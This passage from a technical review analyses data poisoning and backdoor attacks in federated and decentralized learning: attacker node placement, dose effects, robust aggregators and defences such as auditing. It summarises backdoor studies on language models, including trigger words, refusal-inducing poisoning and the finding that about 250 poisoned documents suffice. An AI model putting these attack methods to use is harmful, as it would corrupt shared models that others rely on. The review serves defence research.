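| Eigenvector centrality | 46.6% | 39.2% | 14.7% | 32.6% |
| MaxSpAN-FL | 31.9% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 46.0% |
| Exposure score (swap) | 60.6% | 59.5% | 48.9% | 45.3% |

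Choosing nodes by centrality worked well in the two networks with hubs, but worse than random choice in the other two. MaxSpAN-FL did worse than the centrality measures in the networks with hubs and better in the others, as it had in Piaseczny and colleagues' own experiments. The exposure score did well in all four. Its lead over the best simple method is often within the measurement uncertainty, but its lead over random placement in the networks with hubs is far larger than that uncertainty. An attacker doesn't need the score to do serious damage in a network with hubs, because choosing the nodes with the most links achieves most of the gain.

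The formula also limits what a good placement can achieve. In a fully connected network, or one with a server, five poisoned nodes out of 50 always score 3 over 30 rounds. With Metropolis weights, no set of five in any 50-node network can score above 3.2. So in this model, an attacker who chooses nodes well in a sparse network can do only slightly better than one who chooses at random in a system with a server. A sparse network gives some protection when the attacker chooses badly, but a careful choice can remove it.

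This fits the accuracy test, where the most harmful placements caused nearly the same loss in all six networks. It fits the backdoor test less well, because the best placements reached about 60% in the networks with hubs but only about 45% in those made of tight groups. The exposure score does not explain this difference.

### Can robust aggregators make position irrelevant?

If honest nodes filtered out every poisoned model, the attacker's choice of nodes wouldn't matter. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this with BALANCE, a robust aggregator for networks without a server. Each node accepts a neighbour's model only if that model is close enough to its own. In their settings, the allowed distance shrank during training from 150% to 91% of the length of the node's own parameter vector. The node then weighted the average of the accepted models at 75% and its own model at 25%.

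They tested a random network and a ring from the original evaluation of BALANCE, each with 20 nodes, four of them poisoned. With the original positions, the backdoor's average success rate was 39.2% in the random network and 16.0% on the ring. Moving the poisoned nodes to the positions chosen by the swap method raised the rates to 99.8% and 82.4%.

The ring is the more informative case. All its nodes have the same degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, so only the spacing between the poisoned nodes can make a difference. Four poisoned nodes spaced evenly around a ring of 20 leave every honest node within two steps of a poisoned one. If the four sit side by side, some honest nodes are eight steps from the nearest poisoned one.

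BALANCE sometimes made the backdoor more successful than plain averaging did. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest that filtering can increase the relative influence of poisoned models that stay within the allowed distance. The weights may also have contributed on the ring, where a node gives its neighbours 75% of the weight under BALANCE and 67% under the Metropolis rule. The allowed distance is also large, so a model trained mostly on clean images could carry a backdoor while differing from its neighbours by far less than 91% of its length.

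In a longer test of model poisoning, lasting 300 rounds, poisoned nodes in the optimized positions gradually reduced accuracy, while those in the original positions had little effect. So the advantage of a good position doesn't always fade with time, at least when honest nodes filter the models they receive.

Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the attackers' position also matters for two other robust aggregators, Krum and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the received models. In a scale-free network, Krum worked when the attackers were placed at random but failed when they held the best-connected 25% of the nodes. The geometric median also failed in the second case, with an accuracy of 15%. When the attackers held only the best-connected 15% of the nodes, both methods still reached 89% accuracy.

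A rough calculation explains why the failure came between 15% and 25%. In large scale-free networks of this type, the best-connected fraction $q$ of the nodes has about $\sqrt{q}$ of all link ends. The top 15% therefore make up about 39% of the average honest node's neighbours, and the top 25% make up about half. Both aggregators rely on most of the received models being honest, so they should begin to fail at about this point. If the attacker's nodes were placed at random, 25% of the nodes would make up only 25% of the neighbours. These attackers used model poisoning, but the calculation also applies to nodes with poisoned data.

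Syros and colleagues tested a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. The backdoor still reached a success rate of 100%. The researchers placed the poisoned nodes by PageRank and did not repeat the test with random placement, so it isn't clear how much the nodes' positions contributed to this result.

### What random placement hides

The BALANCE experiment suggests that a defence can seem effective because the poisoned nodes in the test were badly placed. Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed seven earlier papers on attacks and defences in distributed learning and found no common practice for placing attackers. Some papers placed them at random, some chose positions for a particular network, and one used the highest-numbered nodes. Placement makes no difference in fully connected networks, but several of the papers used sparse ones.

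Repeating a test with a few random placements can still miss the most influential nodes. If a network of 50 nodes has one dominant hub, five randomly chosen nodes have a 10% chance of including it, and five such placements have a 59% chance of all missing it. Even if one placement includes the hub, averaging the results hides how bad that placement was. Pham and colleagues found that in gossip learning, too, the same attack can have a very different effect when the attackers are not placed at random.

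Random placement is still the right test for some kinds of bad data. Nobody chooses where faulty sensors and careless annotators appear in the network, and an attacker who can corrupt only one particular hospital's records can't choose a node either. But Syros and colleagues point out that an attacker can often join an open peer-to-peer system under several identities. Such an attacker might be able to create well-connected nodes instead of breaking into existing ones. A fair evaluation would report both random and optimized placement, because random placement estimates the typical damage and optimized placement comes closer to the worst.

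### Unknown links, changing links and uneven data

The exposure score requires the attacker to know every link before training starts. Syros and colleagues tested an attacker who could observe only 20% of the nodes, which in a network of 60 means choosing three from 12. With evenly mixed data, the backdoor spread more slowly than when the attacker could see the whole network, but it eventually succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99%. This was a small-world network, and a partial view might be less useful in a network with a few large hubs, since the attacker could easily miss them.

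Links can also change after the attacker has chosen which nodes to poison. Piaseczny and colleagues tested this by removing between 10% and 30% of the nodes and between 2% and 20% of the links. In the distance-based networks, MaxSpAN-FL and its hopping version remained the most harmful methods, but the final accuracy under the hopping version rose from 21.9% with the fewest failures to 27.6% with the most. In the preferential-attachment networks, random placement did the most damage in three of the four settings. Those networks were so sparse that a few failures could split them, which may have cut off the carefully chosen nodes. The failures happened once, before training continued, so the experiment doesn't represent vehicles whose links change throughout training.

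How much position matters in the long run also depends on how quickly honest training removes the poison. In the model by Pan and Tang, the upper limit on the backdoor's strength at a node $d$ steps from the source contains the factor $(1-\lambda)^d$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction that honest training removes each round. At eight steps, this factor is 0.66 if training removes 5% and 0.004 if it removes half. An attacker whose poison fades quickly therefore needs a poisoned node near every target, however long training lasts, whereas distance mainly delays poison that barely fades.

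Gabrielli and Tolomei tested a white-square backdoor, which is a kind that fades slowly, on a small classifier with about 100,000 parameters. Syros and colleagues used a larger convolutional network in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and the poisoned nodes' position still affected how fast the backdoor spread. But even that network, with about 550,000 parameters, is tiny by current standards.

The limited evidence on uneven data is a more serious gap. Gabrielli and Tolomei gave all the nodes evenly mixed data, so the nodes differed only in their links. Piaseczny and colleagues also tried uneven data and found that the placement of the poisoned nodes made less difference. This doesn't show that position matters less when data are uneven, because part of the reason is that the classifiers had little accuracy to lose. When each node in the distance-based networks had images of only one class, accuracy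 was 18.7% without an attack, and most placements reduced it to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

None of the three studies chose which nodes to poison based on the data the nodes held. An attacker who wants 7s classified as 1s might do better by poisoning a modestly connected node whose neighbours have few 7s than a hub whose neighbours have thousands.

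## How does the damage grow with the strength of the attack?

The damage depends on the strength of the attack as well as on which nodes are poisoned. Attack strength has four components: the share of nodes the attacker poisons, the share of samples altered at each one, the size of each alteration, and the rounds in which the poisoned nodes take part. A figure such as "10% poisoned" can therefore describe very different attacks.

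The share of nodes and the share of samples multiply. Suppose all nodes have the same amount of data, an attacker poisons a share $b$ of them, and each poisoned node flips a share $a$ of its labels. Then a share $ab$ of all the labels in the network is wrong. If 10% of the nodes flip half their labels, the diluted rate is 5%. For nodes of unequal size it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \text{ poisoned}} a_i\, n_i ,$$

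where $n_i$ is the number of samples at node $i$ and $n$ is the total. The vehicle experiments by Demir and colleagues fit this fairly well, since flipping every label at 25 vehicles did about as much damage as flipping half the labels at 47.

The rate of wrong labels within one class can be much higher than the diluted rate. Take 100 nodes with 1,000 digit images each, including 10,000 images of 7s in total. Ten poisoned nodes that flip half their labels produce 5,000 wrong labels. If they pick the images at random, about 500 of these are 7s, so 5% of the 7s are mislabelled, as for every other digit. If the poisoned nodes have evenly mixed data and flip only their 7s, they produce 1,000 wrong labels, which is 1% of all labels but 10% of the 7s. If each poisoned node instead holds 500 7s, flipping them all produces 5,000 wrong labels and mislabels half of the network's 7s. At that point the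 model misclassifies even clear 7s. The rate within a class cannot exceed the share of that class's samples that the poisoned nodes hold.

The size of an alteration is harder to compare across attacks. The size of a change to an input is a distance, like the attacker's budget in the support vector machine game. A flipped label has no such distance, although some wrong labels affect the classifier more than others. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared an attack that swaps labels by a fixed rule with one that gives each sample the label to which a stand-in model assigns the lowest probability. Which attack did more damage depended on the dataset, and the second weakened when the stand-in's architecture differed from the real model's.

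### Label flips at 2% to 50% of the nodes

An early set of measurements comes from Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They divided CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST evenly and at random among 50 nodes. A server selected five nodes per round for 200 rounds and took a plain average of their models. Each poisoned node relabelled all its images of one class as another class, for example dogs as cats. The researchers measured recall, the share of a class's test images that the classifier recognises, and averaged ten runs. The last three columns give the loss of recall in percentage points for the class under attack:

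| Nodes poisoned | Labels wrong in the whole network | Dogs as cats | Trousers as dresses | Shirts as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 4% | 0.4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 2% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 3% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 4% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

The damage doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of poisoning. A single poisoned node out of 50 had almost no effect. For trousers, the loss stayed below 3 points up to 20% poisoning, then jumped to 40 points.

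With 40% of the nodes poisoned, the classifier no longer recognised any dogs, although only 4% of all training labels were wrong. Overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, a drop that an operator might attribute to chance. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so missing them all lowers accuracy by about 7 points, and the classifier presumably offset part of that loss by recognising more cats.

The earlier calculation for class-to-class flips explains part of the steep rise. When 40% of the dogs are labelled "cat", the best classifier for the corrupted data classifies as a cat any picture that is more than a fifth as likely to show a cat as a dog. Many small, blurry photographs meet that condition. The calculation doesn't predict a recall of zero, though, because clear pictures of dogs should still be classified correctly until half of them are mislabelled. The mislabelling probably did more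 damage here, where separately trained networks were averaged, than it would have done to a network trained on the pooled data.

Tolpegin and colleagues found no tendency for attacks to work best on two classes that the classifier already confuses. Without an attack, the classifier mistook 200 dogs for cats but only 16 airplanes for birds, yet relabelling airplanes as birds was often more damaging than relabelling dogs as cats.

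### Early and late poison

In the same study, the effect of flipped labels faded quickly once the poisoned nodes stopped taking part. When they took part only before round 75, recall dropped but soon recovered and ended at about the level of a clean run, though a few of the CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds. When they took part only from round 75 onward, the final CIFAR-10 model in the example shown had about 10% lower recall than a clean one.

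Under late poisoning, the result also depended on whether the last round happened to include a poisoned node. If five of 50 nodes are poisoned and each round uses five nodes, 42% of rounds include at least one poisoned node. A single poisoned node gives a round a dose of 20%, twice the network's average. Recall for dogs ended at 57.5% if the final round included a poisoned node and at 73.1% if it didn't. For coats in FashionMNIST, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. An increase of three or four poisoned nodes from one round to the next could lower recall by 40 to 60 points, and an equal decrease could raise it by as much.

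An attacker can exploit this by making the poisoned nodes available more often. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are absent during the day. They simulated the attacker's higher availability by giving each place in a round a 60% to 90% chance of going to a poisoned node. When at least 10% of the nodes were poisoned, higher availability lowered recall, with losses of more than 20 points. With only one or two poisoned nodes, it made little difference because a 60% chance already put them in nearly every round.

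Timing matters less for backdoors, which, as described earlier, fade much more slowly than flipped labels once an attack stops.

### Doses that a large deployment might face

Five poisoned nodes out of 50 would correspond to 100 million poisoned phones in a system with a billion, so Shejwalkar and colleagues tested far smaller shares. In their largest experiment, they split FEMNIST among 34,000 nodes, and the server selected 50 nodes in each of 500 rounds. They consider 0.1% the realistic maximum for data poisoning, which here means 34 poisoned nodes. At that share, about 95% of rounds include no poisoned nodes, and poisoned nodes make up about 25 of the 25,000 selections over the whole run.

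Even the small loss of accuracy at this share required an extreme amount of poisoned data at each poisoned node. An honest node had about 20 images on average, while a poisoned node trained on 20,000, which the attacker produced by pooling the data of all the poisoned nodes, flipping the labels and adding noisy copies. With batches of ten and five passes through the data, an honest node takes about 10 gradient steps per round and a poisoned node takes 10,000, so the poisoned node's model moves much farther. The 2-point loss mentioned earlier comes from the paper's introduction, but the loss in its results section is about 5 points.

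The researchers think an attacker could realistically add at most 100 times the average dataset to a node. They describe the losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 as negligible at that size, even with 1% of the nodes poisoned, but add that the loss under plain averaging depends on the dataset.

In a further test with 50 large organisations, the attacker controlled some of the people whose records the organisations collect, such as bank customers. Each person under the attacker's control could submit 100 times the average amount of data. Data poisoning had no effect on accuracy, whether these people were spread over all the organisations or concentrated in a few. This is surprising because if one person in 1,000 submits 100 times as much data as each of the others, that person supplies about 9% of the total.

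The pattern of flips may explain this, because swapping labels in both directions between two classes doesn't move the best boundary between them when the data are evenly mixed. An attacker who spreads wrong labels across every class in this way uses them inefficiently.

These results therefore don't apply to attacks on one class or to backdoors, and Shejwalkar and colleagues restrict their conclusions to untargeted attacks. They note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even in systems with strong defences, citing Wang and colleagues' work on rare inputs.

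A bound by Peng and colleagues helps relate small doses to large ones. If a share $\delta$ of the nodes is poisoned and their gradients differ from the honest average by at most $A$, plain averaging shifts the combined gradient by at most $\delta A$. The bound on the remaining error after $T$ rounds is

$$\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2 \le \frac{8\,(f(x_0)-f^*)}{\gamma T} + 10\,\delta^2 A^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the honest nodes' average loss, $f^*$ is a lower limit on it, $x_0$ is the starting model, $\hat x$ is the best model by the paper's criterion, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second. Going from 0.1% of the nodes to 10% multiplies the second term by 10,000. For flipped labels $A$ has a fixed upper limit, so the attacker can increase this term only by poisoning more nodes. The bound concerns the gradient, not accuracy, and gives only the most that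 could go wrong. Still, it shows that there is no contradiction between the tiny losses at 0.1% and the large ones at 20% or more.

### Fine-tuning a model that already works

Developers increasingly use federated learning only to adapt, or fine-tune, a model that is already trained. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested backdoors in such a system in *Federated Art Chase*. Their image classifier already recognised ten kinds of simple sketches with almost 98% accuracy. Ten nodes, with sketches divided unevenly among them, then trained only its last layer (12,810 of about 971,000 parameters) for 50 rounds.

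The backdoor's success rate was 21.9% with 30% of the nodes poisoned, 31.3% with 50% and 54.7% with 100%, while accuracy on clean sketches fell by at most 0.8 points. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the amount of poisoned data reaching the average explains an attack's strength better than the nominal share of malicious nodes. Their label-flipping attack worked only when most of the attacked class was relabelled, which is consistent with the threshold of one half for clear images.

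The backdoor failed almost half the time even when every node was poisoned, with no honest nodes to dilute the attack. This was probably because the earlier layers were frozen. No node could retrain them to detect the mark, so the last layer could respond to it only as far as those layers already detected it.

Language models seem less resistant to poisoning. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer questions. Ten nodes with evenly mixed data trained small add-on matrices for 100 rounds while the rest of the model stayed fixed. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a meaningless string such as "tq". The researchers assumed that every node was honest and that the poisoned samples came from public or crowdsourced data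 the nodes had used without checking.

Their results can be arranged by diluted rate:

| Nodes with poison | Poisoned samples at each | Diluted rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| All | 2% | 2% | over 70% |
| 40% | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| All | 6% or more | 6% or more | about 95% |

Attack success rises steeply somewhere between 1% and 2% poisoning. The diluted rate doesn't fully explain the damage, since 2% spread over all the nodes did about as much as 4% concentrated at four of them. A likely reason is that poisoned samples at the same node partly duplicate one another. Once local training has taught a node's copy of the model to respond to the trigger, more poisoned samples there change it little, and averaging with the clean nodes then dilutes what it has learned. The comparison is rough because the success rates are lower limits and come from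 separate experiments.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how the poison's influence changes during training. They estimated a backdoor direction $v$ from the difference between the average update of the nodes with poison and that of the clean nodes. They then split the combined update $\Delta$ into a part along $v$ and the rest:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\|\mathrm{Proj}_v \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta - \mathrm{Proj}_v \Delta\|^2} .$$

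This "backdoor signal-to-noise ratio" rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. The ratio can decline while the backdoor remains because, as described earlier, poisoned samples produce smaller gradients once the model has learned the attacker's answer, and nodes with poison then send nearly the same updates as clean ones. The peak came earlier when more nodes had poison. It also grew higher until half the nodes had poison, then fell, which the researchers attribute to the estimate of $v$ becoming unreliable when few clean nodes are left.

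Other recent experiments on language models also show that a larger share of poison makes attacks more successful, but the share required varies with the attacker's aim. In *FedGraph* (2026), raising the poisoning rate increased the average attack success rate under plain averaging from 38.3% to 74.8%, but also made the malicious nodes easier to detect. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model refuse requests about chosen topics. With 10% of the nodes malicious, poisoned data produced refusals in 58.75% of cases. Model poisoning, which gives the attacker direct control of the model, produced them in 66.25%, only 7.5 percentage points more.

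The attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) aims to make the shared model reveal private text that other nodes hold. One malicious node out of ten, holding only poisoned samples, was enough to extract 83% to 100% of the 100 secrets it targeted. The backdoor of Zhao and colleagues failed with the same share of malicious nodes. But the two attacks had different aims, and if the nodes hold equal amounts of data, poisoned samples made up 10% of all training data in this attack and 1% in the backdoor attack.

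### Does the number of poisoned samples matter, or their share?

Most of these experiments can't show whether the damage depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the data, because they keep the total amount of data fixed, so the two rise together. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two, but in centralized training, where one developer has all the data.

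They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish. To check whether model size was confusing the comparison, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each setting, 72 in total.

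The backdoor worked in every model with 250 poisoned documents, but in none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed. They also tested a backdoor that switches a model's language from English to German, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed.

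With flipped labels, by contrast, the outcome depends on the share of wrong labels within a class. The reason for the difference is probably the same as for the rare inputs described earlier. Correctly labelled photographs of dogs contradict the label "cat" on other dogs, but clean text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which compensates for the greater amount of clean data.

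The attack also needed more poisoned samples in total when the researchers packed more of them into each batch. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and dense batches provide fewer steps for the same number of samples. In fine-tuning, the attack worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly, and clean training afterwards eventually reduced its success to almost zero. Clean training removed a backdoor more slowly when the model had been poisoned during pretraining.

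### What averaging might change

In central training, the effect of 250 poisoned documents can stay constant as the amount of clean data grows, because the extra data adds more training steps. If the batch size stays the same, a poisoned document has the same weight in its batch whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion. Averaging across nodes removes this advantage for the attacker.

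Suppose one node out of $M$ equal ones is poisoned, and each time it takes part, local training moves its model by $c$ toward the backdoor. The server selects $m$ nodes per round, so the poisoned node takes part in a share $m/M$ of the rounds, and its change has a weight of $1/m$ in the average. If nothing removes the changes, then over $R$ rounds they add up to

$$R \cdot \frac{m}{M} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot c = \frac{Rc}{M} .$$

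The number of nodes selected per round cancels out, which fits the finding by Shejwalkar and colleagues that it had no noticeable effect on data poisoning. The total number of nodes still matters, since in 100 rounds the poisoned node adds $10c$ in a network of 10 nodes but only $0.1c$ in a network of 1,000. A fixed number of poisoned documents should therefore lose its effect as honest nodes join, unless the number of rounds grows in proportion. In that case, the number of poisoned documents would matter again, as in central training.

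A few poisoned documents can still have more effect than they would in a single pass over a central dataset, because a node trains on the same documents every time the server selects it. The attacker could also plant the documents in public sources that many nodes use. A hundred nodes with two or three poisoned documents each would probably do more damage than one node with 250, for the same reason that evenly spread poison worked well in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

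A direct test would add honest nodes while keeping the number of poisoned documents and the number of rounds fixed. Zhao and colleagues, like Perifanis and Pavlidis, used ten nodes in their main experiments, so their results can't show whether 250 poisoned documents would be enough in a network of thousands of nodes.

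## Which defences work, and can the network itself be one?

Robust aggregators act only when models are combined, and some backdoors get past them. Other defences act on the samples before training, on the updates, on the exchange between neighbours or on the links. Tian, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks* that most existing defences were designed for ordinary distributed learning and typically suit federated learning badly. One likely reason is that filtering samples requires access to them.

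### Giving suspect samples less weight

The simplest filters remove samples that look odd. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) tested several of them on SVMs. Two, one based on a sample's loss and one on its nearest neighbours, had F1 scores below 0.1 at identifying poisoned samples. With that score, a filter that flags as many samples as the attacker poisoned would find fewer than one in ten of the poisoned ones. Most of the methods also lost accuracy quickly with increases in the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the samples vary.

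Removing an honest sample by mistake loses it completely, so a gentler option is to reduce its weight. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe and colleagues multiply each sample's error term in the SVM by a weight $\beta_i$ between 0.1 and 1. The weight depends on the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from the sample to its $k$ nearest neighbours, through an estimate of the local intrinsic dimensionality:

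$$\mathrm{LID} = -\Big(\frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1} .$$

If a sample has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If they are at 7, 8, 9 and 10, it is 5.8, because the neighbours are all about equally far away. The method calculates this estimate twice, once among samples with the same label and once among samples with the other label, and divides the first by the second. A digit 7 labelled as a 1 is far from the 1s and close to the 7s, so with these distances its ratio is about 3.5. With the correct label, the ratio would be 0.3.

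The published version, K-LID, replaces each distance $r$ by $e^{\gamma r^2} - 1$, which helps when the two classes are interwoven. The weight is then

$$\beta_i = 0.55 - 0.45 \tanh(a\,\text{K-LID}_i - b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from comparing how common each value is among clean and among attacked samples. If 30% of the labels were wrong and the weights were perfect, the wrong labels would have only about 4% of the total weight.

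The researchers tested the method against five ways of choosing labels to flip and three ways of altering inputs, on datasets with 364 to 1,500 training samples. They raised the poisoned share from zero to 30% and report that the weights reduced error rates by 10% on average. These tests favoured the defence in two ways. The learner could compare the K-LID values of clean and attacked samples directly, whereas a real operator would have to simulate an attack or ask an expert to check some of the data. The attackers also did not account for the weights, although they knew the training data and the SVM's settings. An attacker who did could choose samples whose K-LID would stay normal after their labels were flipped.

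The distributed test simulated five radio receivers that learned to tell malicious transmitters from civilian ones. The researchers poisoned the pooled data and then distributed it at random, so no receiver held only bad samples. Poison concentrated at a node would be harder to catch. If every 7 there is labelled 1, each has many close neighbours with the same label and looks normal. An attacker who controls the node can also turn the filter off, as with the vehicle filters described earlier.

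### Grouping gradients to find flipped labels

The server has no access to the nodes' labels, but flipped labels leave a pattern in the updates. With softmax, changing a label from 7 to 1 alters only the two rows of the last layer's gradient for those classes. LFighter, a defence for federated learning by Jebreel and colleagues, uses this pattern to pick out the two classes that seem to be involved. It then sorts the nodes into two groups by their gradients for those classes and excludes the group that looks like the attackers, based on its size and how similar its members are.

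With evenly mixed data and a well-trained classifier, the two groups should be easy to separate. If a tenth of each node's images are 7s and the poisoned nodes relabel all their 7s as 1s, the average error at a poisoned node is about +0.1 in the row for 7 and −0.1 in the row for 1. At an honest node, both averages are close to zero.

The groups overlap when honest nodes hold different classes. Suppose each node has a single digit and, early in training, the classifier gives every digit a probability of 10%. The honest node with 1s has an error of −0.9 in the row for 1 and +0.1 in the row for 7. A poisoned node with 7s labelled as 1s has the same errors, so the two gradients differ only because the errors are multiplied by different images. A grouping may well put these two nodes together, and excluding both would remove the network's only correctly labelled 1s.

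The pattern is also specific to label flips between two classes. A backdoor that relabels marked images of every digit as 0 instead spreads its effect over all ten rows.

### Verification and rejection between neighbours

Without a server, each node has to judge its neighbours itself. Zhang and Zhu proposed two rules for this in their 2017 paper on distributed SVMs. Under the verification rule, a node uses a neighbour's line only if that line is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the node's own. All the lines should be nearly the same during normal training, so a very different one suggests an attack.

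In a test with four nodes, one of them under attack, and 60 training samples per node, an honest node using the rule with $\tau = 0.1$ had an error close to its level without an attack. But the compromised node's error was higher than with no defence. That node applies the rule too, so it discards its honest neighbours' lines, which would otherwise have partly corrected its own. Under data poisoning, the node harmed in this way may itself be a victim, such as a hospital whose records somebody has altered.

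The tolerance is hard to set. On the Spambase e-mails, $\tau = 10$ let some of the poison through. With $\tau = 0.001$, the network's error under attack was higher than with no defence, and it stayed above the normal level even without an attacker. If nodes start from random lines, those lines may never get close enough for the nodes to begin exchanging them, and each node then learns mostly from its own 60 samples.

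The rejection rule instead looks at how much a node's own values change from one round to the next. Zhang and Zhu combine the changes in its shared line and in its running total of disagreement into one number, $J$. Without an attack, the sum of these numbers over the network never rises. A single node's number can rise, so the rule allows some slack and accepts an update only if

$$J^{(t+1)} \le \rho\, J^{(t)} .$$

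Otherwise the node keeps its previous values. On Spambase, $\rho = 1.5$ reduced the damage without slowing normal training. Setting $\rho = 1$ also helped under attack, but it slowed training when there was no attack. With $\rho = 100$, the error was higher than without the rule. Even with the best setting, a patient attacker could increase the changes by a factor of 1.5 each round, making them almost 58 times larger after ten rounds.

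A more basic problem is that the rule detects disturbance rather than bad data. The theorem behind it holds for any fixed training set, including one with wrong labels. If an attacker corrupts the samples before training and then leaves them alone, the changes shrink as they would on clean data, and the rule has little to reject. Zhang and Zhu's attacker recalculates its attack in every round, which makes it easier to notice. Weerasinghe and colleagues also point out that the rule assumes clean initial data and doesn't work with the most common type of curved SVM boundary. The attacker didn't try to stay within the limit in either test.

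### Testing a neighbour's model with secret inputs

An attacker can evade defences that compare parameters by keeping its own close to the honest ones. Pan and Tang instead propose active auditing, in which a node runs each model it receives from a neighbour on inputs the sender doesn't know and checks the model's behaviour for three signs of a backdoor.

The first sign is confidence about nonsense. An honest classifier should be unsure about a random image, whereas one with a backdoor may lean strongly toward the attacker's class. For a probe $x$ and $K$ classes, the score is

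$$p_{\max}(x)\,\Big(1 - \frac{H(x)}{\ln K}\Big),$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability the model gives to any class and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. The auditor keeps the highest score over several probes. With five classes, a model that gives each class 20% scores 0, and one that gives a single class 90% and divides the rest equally scores 0.64.

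An attacker could train the model to be unsure about noise, but Pan and Tang argue that the model would then need a very sharp boundary around the clean data. The second test therefore adds small random changes to the model's internal values and measures how much its answers shift. The third test runs a few clean samples through the model and checks whether a small number of neurons respond far more strongly than the rest.

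The auditor measures how far each neighbour's result lies from the median, in units of the median distance. It adds the deviations from the three tests, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and converts the sum into a reward, $e^{-(z_1+z_2+z_3)}$. A neighbour's trust score starts at 0.5 and moves toward its latest rewards. In the experiments, the auditor ignored neighbours whose score was 0.4 or lower.

This formula can penalise honest nodes. By the definition of a median, at least half of the audited neighbours have a deviation of 1 or more on any one test, so their reward is at most $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, even if nobody is attacking. An honest node that is always in the more unusual half therefore gradually falls below the threshold. If data is evenly mixed, different nodes may be in that half each round, but a node with unusual data could always be in it. Pan and Tang acknowledge that beyond some level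 of heterogeneity, their method and competing methods cannot distinguish extreme honest updates from malicious ones.

### Where to put the auditors

Auditing takes computing time, so only four of the 20 nodes in the experiments do it. Pan and Tang choose them so that as many nodes as possible have an auditor as a neighbour. In a scale-free network, they pick from the nodes with the most links and those on many short paths. Where all nodes have the same number of links, they consider only how many nodes would have an auditor as a neighbour. An ordinary node gives 50% of the weight to its own model, 45% to neighbours that are auditors and 5% to its other neighbours combined.

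The experiments covered two tasks over 15 rounds: sorting sentences from medical abstracts with a small language model, and recognising traffic signs with a convolutional network. The table shows the backdoor's success rate with 30% of the nodes malicious. Every honest node used the competing defences, including FLAME, which groups updates to isolate malicious ones.

| Defence | Text, scale-free | Text, equal degrees | Signs, scale-free | Signs, equal degrees |
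|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 59.4% | 75.4% | 59.9% | 72.6% |
| Krum | 40.2% | 36.1% | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.1% | 40.3% | 26.9% | 22.1% |
| FLAME | 12.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Four auditors, placed at random | 28.8% | 26.9% | 12.7% | 11.1% |
| Four auditors, placed by the network's shape | 9.9% | 19.3% | 4.1% | 5.0% |

Well-placed auditors did best in three of the four settings. FLAME was also effective, but accuracy on ordinary inputs was lower, at about 62% for text and 73% for signs, compared with about 70% and 85% with the auditors. When only 10% of the nodes were malicious, the plain trimmed mean did about as well as the auditors on text.

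Good placement helped most clearly in the text task on the scale-free network, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 28.8% to 9.9%. In the same task on the network with equal degrees, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Each figure averages only three runs, and a separate test of the method's parameters gave 14.0% with apparently the same settings that produced the 9.9%.

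Placing auditors at the hubs keeps malicious nodes out of those positions, so part of the improvement may come from the attacker having worse positions. Another part may come from the fixed weights. In a network where every node has four neighbours, equal averaging would give one poisoned neighbour 20% of the weight, while these weights give it at most 5%, regardless of the audit results. No test separated the effect of the weights from that of the audits.

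The design also depends on the auditors being honest. An attacker who captured an auditor would get up to 45% of the weight at each ordinary neighbour, and the method places auditors where they reach the most nodes. The experiments excluded this case and kept malicious nodes to fewer than half of any auditor's neighbours.

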